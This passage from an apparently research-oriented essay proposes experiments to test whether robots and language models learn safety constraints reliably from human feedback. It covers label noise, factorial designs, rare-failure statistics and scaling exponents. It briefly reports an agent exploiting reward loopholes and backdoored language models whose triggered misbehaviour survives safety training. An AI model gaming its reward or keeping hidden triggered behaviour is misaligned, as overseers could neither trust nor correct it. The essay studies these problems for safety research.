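| Nakamura and colleagues, real arm | Researchers | Camera images | 1 | Yes, spilled sweets | No, but new bags |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Text | Single answers to prompts | No | New prompts |
| Gong and colleagues, human trial | People | Sensor readings | 2 | No | No |
| Gong and colleagues, main tests | Program | Sensor readings | 38 | Yes | No |
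| Chirra and colleagues | Program | Sensor readings | 11 | Yes | No, but a new robot |
| Li and colleagues, robots | Program | 12 to 350 numbers | 6 | Yes | No |
| *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, robots | Program imitating a crowd | Sensor readings | 6 environments, several goals in each | Yes | Some new goals |
| Slutzky and colleagues, quadcopter | None (a teacher's actions) | 12 numbers | 30 targets | Yes, but not used for scoring | 10 new targets |
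| Plaut | Language models | Text | 144 | No | Yes |

None of these studies combines human labels, a known true cost and new tasks. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* includes some test goals that played no part in the labelling, but a program wrote the labels, and the main results are averages over both new and old goals.

### Real people and realistic settings

Robotics researchers also rarely combine large groups of people with realistic settings. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that learn from people, all with real participants. It lists five studies in realistic surroundings and five with large numbers of participants, and only one study is in both groups. Ten had fewer than 25 participants. Four measured robot behaviour that affects safety, such as collisions,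 but none of these was among the five large studies.

Coroiu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality while a robot carried crates around them. One group chose when to rate whether the robot kept its distance, and the other was prompted to rate it after every third delivery. The prompted group gave more ratings (about nine each, compared with five), and 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. But the unprompted ratings were much closer to how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged positive ratings.

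The robot didn't learn from these ratings, so the experiment tests only the labels. But it shows that how raters are asked can change their labels, and that detecting this requires a measure of safety other than the labels.

### Varying three things together

A decisive test could use a simulated warehouse where a delivery robot steers by camera images and the simulator records any damage or injury. The experimenters vary the size of the problem by changing the number of kinds of hazard, from 2 to 200, rather than the number of pixels. The robot trains on 10, 100 or 1,000 delivery jobs and is then tested on new ones. Some of the human overseers who label its behaviour have plenty of time, some have to hurry, and some watch through a camera that can't show one kind of hazard, so everyone in that last group has the same blind spot.

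Suppose that in a small warehouse the robot causes damage on 1% of trips, whether its overseers were careful or hurried. In a large warehouse with careful overseers, the figure is 2%. An experimenter who changed one factor at a time would run only these three tests, conclude that hurried labels do no harm, and expect 2% in a large warehouse with hurried overseers. The real figure could be 15%. Statisticians measure this kind of effect with the interaction

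$$I=(V_{\text{large, hurried}}-V_{\text{large, careful}})-(V_{\text{small, hurried}}-V_{\text{small, careful}}),$$

where $V$ is the rate of damage. Here $I$ is 13 percentage points, and nobody can calculate it without the fourth test. The number of training jobs could matter in the same way, if a thousand jobs let the robot recover from labels that ruin it after ten. A factorial design tests every combination of the factors, so it would detect both effects.

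Recent experiments give conflicting hints about whether label errors do more damage on harder problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), language models trained with wrong reference answers lost the most accuracy on AIME, a set of difficult competition math problems. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on safety questions was 90% with clean labels and stayed above 74% under every kind of noise except completely random labels. Neither experiment trained an agent under a safety constraint.

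People make more mistakes on hard tasks, so comparing easy tasks with hard ones wouldn't settle the matter. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large set of human comparisons, are wrong, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The experimenters would have to measure the overseers' error rate in each warehouse, then randomly flip labels in the small warehouses until the rates match.

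Equal error rates can have very different effects. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned from a small vision-language model's comparisons even though 46% of them were wrong, while an agent given the same share of random errors failed completely. Perhaps the model erred mostly when comparing recordings of nearly equal quality, where a wrong answer does little harm. The warehouse test therefore needs an extra group of agents trained on correct labels, with some flipped at random to match the human error rate.

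Real people may also judge by a different standard from the experimenter's. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human preferences contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of cases on two datasets of a simulated robot hand. Random guesses would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the annotators were probably considering something the reward left out. An experiment that counted all such answers as mistakes would confuse bad labels with a badly defined reward. Damage and injury are a better measure of true cost than a formula known only to the experimenter, because overseers can also be asked to prevent them.

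### Training past the point of success

Nobody who designs or tunes the method should see the true cost until the test ends, whereas Li and colleagues used it to choose their settings. A separate team can use the true cost to train a comparison agent for each warehouse and check whether the labels or the algorithm caused a failure.

A decisive experiment would have to consider violations and lost reward together. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, Gong and colleagues' agent earned a normalised reward of 0.37 with a cost 27% below the limit. An agent trained by another method with the true rewards and costs earned 0.69 but exceeded the limit by 12%. It isn't clear how much of the difference in reward comes from the labels and how much from the second agent taking more risks. Training each agent under several cost limits would give a curve of reward against true cost, so experimenters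 could compare rewards at the same level of safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* plotted such a curve for its main rival by trying ten weights on the learned reward.

Training also has to continue after the learned cost looks good, since the Road Runner agent found its second loophole only after 16 million frames. How long it should continue depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A much larger model made the comparisons, and its scores served as the true reward. A language model then wrote up to 8,192 answers to each prompt, and the learned reward picked the best. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

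$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

More comparisons therefore make it worthwhile to optimise further, but with strongly diminishing returns. In the experiments, the best true reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the two were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the best reward by only about 40%. The pattern held when a third of the labels were flipped. However, Aouad and colleagues studied rewards rather than safety costs, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

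If the same formula applies to the warehouse, giving every robot the same amount of training could stop those with many labels before they reach their best performance and push those with few labels well past theirs. The team should therefore train all the robots for a long time, save copies along the way, and score every copy against the true cost afterwards.

### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

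If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trip, the chance that $n$ independent trips are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 trips therefore takes about 30,000 trips without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test allows one failure. A robot whose true rate is one failure in 20,000 trips meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure.

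Existing tests are much too short for such claims. Rahtz and colleagues ran 1,500 test episodes in each version of their arena, so even a perfect record would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 500. In the human trial by Gong and colleagues, even 30 safe runs out of 30 would have been consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. Longer tests can be slow, since 30,000 episodes run one after another would take more than 300 days at 15 minutes each, which is how long an episode takes with planning in the 3D arena.

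All those trips test a single trained robot, and another training run might produce a worse one. If five training runs each produce a safe robot, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that produce an unsafe one is still 45%. Getting that bound below 10% takes 29 runs that all produce safe robots. Most of the studies in the table averaged their results over three to five runs.

Five warehouse sizes, three label conditions and three numbers of training jobs make 45 combinations. Five training runs for each combination would produce 225 robots, and testing each robot on 30,000 trips would require nearly seven million trips. It would be more practical to choose hazards that cause failures often enough to count, and to run the 30,000-trip test on only a few robots.

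The experimenters can also shorten the long test if they know where failures happen. Suppose the robot can fail only when someone steps out from behind a shelf, which happens on one trip in 100. If they stage that situation 300 times without a failure, they can bound the failure rate there at 1%, or 1 in 10,000 over all trips. They still need the long test if the robot can also fail in ways that nobody thought to stage.

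The bound also no longer applies when conditions change, as in the high-confidence test for language models. Suppose the robot passes the test with 30,000 trips on dry floors and no failures. In winter, one trip in 100 crosses ice, and the robot fails on a tenth of those, so it fails on one trip in 1,000 overall. That is ten times the bound from the test.

### Results that would count for each side

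Optimists and sceptics make different predictions about how much labelling a larger problem needs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) offers a way to measure this for language models. For each kind of risk, it expresses the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as $B(N)=aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is model size. The target should include a limit on refusals of harmless requests, so that a model can't meet it by refusing everything.

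In the warehouse, $N$ would be the number of kinds of hazard and $B$ the number of labels needed to keep damage below a set rate without losing too much reward. If $B$ grows as $N^\alpha$, ten times as many kinds of hazard need about three times as many labels when $\alpha=0.5$ and a hundred times as many when $\alpha=2$. An exponent clearly below 1 would support the optimists, because each additional kind of hazard would need fewer labels than the last. An exponent above 1 would support the sceptics, as would finding that no number of labels was enough.

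Canale's results look encouraging. The computing effort needed to make text classifiers resist attacks grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is model size. For language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes. But these exponents only measure how effort grows with model size, because the tasks stayed the same.

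Small experiments can also make the exponent look too low. Suppose a warehouse of size $N$ needs $100\sqrt N$ labels for its common hazards and $N^{1.5}$ for its rare ones. Going from size 1 to size 10 raises the total from 101 to about 350, an exponent of 0.54. At that rate, a warehouse of size 1,000 would need about 4,100 labels, but it needs almost 35,000. The rare hazards add little to the total at small sizes but account for most of it at size 1,000. Canale proves that this bias arises whenever the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents.

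The experiment also has to measure the number of labels at each size to within about 11% if it is to estimate the exponent to within 0.1, assuming five sizes spread over a hundredfold range. Both sides should agree in advance on which results would support each side and which would leave the question open. Canale set such rules beforehand, and an exponent of 0.89 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was too uncertain to classify under them.

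Label errors give another test. If the interaction $I$ stays near zero as the warehouse grows, the optimists can fairly extrapolate from noise tests in small simulators, but if $I$ keeps rising, those tests are misleading. The camera with a blind spot is the most important case because extra labels can't make up for what it misses.

The experiment would have to measure whether safety on new tasks catches up with skill as the number of training jobs grows. For example, a robot might complete 60%, 80% and 90% of new deliveries after 10, 100 and 1,000 training jobs. If the share of those completed deliveries that are safe rises from 70% to 85% and then 97%, the early failures probably came from too little variety in training. If that share stays near 70%, Slutzky and colleagues have a much stronger case that safety is inherently harder to transfer. The experiment would also need to test the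 agent trained on the true cost. If that agent's share stays near 70% too, the difficulty lies in carrying safe behaviour over to new tasks, and better human labels wouldn't solve it.

### When nobody can judge what is safe

The warehouse test works because a simulator can count the damage. People most need to learn a constraint from feedback when nobody can write a program that does this. If overseers can't judge safety either, there is no true measure of the damage to check their judgments against. Researchers would then have to treat success in the warehouse as evidence that the method works on problems where the damage can't be measured.

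Tasks whose outcome becomes clear later are a partial remedy. Suppose a robot stacks crates in the evening, and overseers judge from photographs whether each stack is safe. By morning, some stacks have fallen, and the overseers couldn't have reliably predicted which. The experimenters can train the robot on the evening labels and score it on the morning results.

Experimenters could also plant a danger that the overseers don't know about. Canale trained language models to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared. Safety training that used the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples, but the behaviour survived training without the trigger at four of five model sizes. A danger that overseers don't know to look for may survive training in the same way, although Canale warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones.

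Later outcomes are incomplete evidence of how dangerous an action was. A badly built stack may stand all night by luck, so the experimenters need many stacks of each kind to estimate how dangerous that kind is. If an overseer stops the robot before it places a crate, nobody learns whether that stack would have fallen. Some harm takes years to appear or never gets traced to its cause.

The experimenters could still use tasks of increasing difficulty, from stacks that anyone can judge to stacks whose collapse nobody predicts. If the robot's safety falls steadily as the overseers' predictions get worse, we have little reason to expect safety to recover on tasks where nobody can ever check the outcome.
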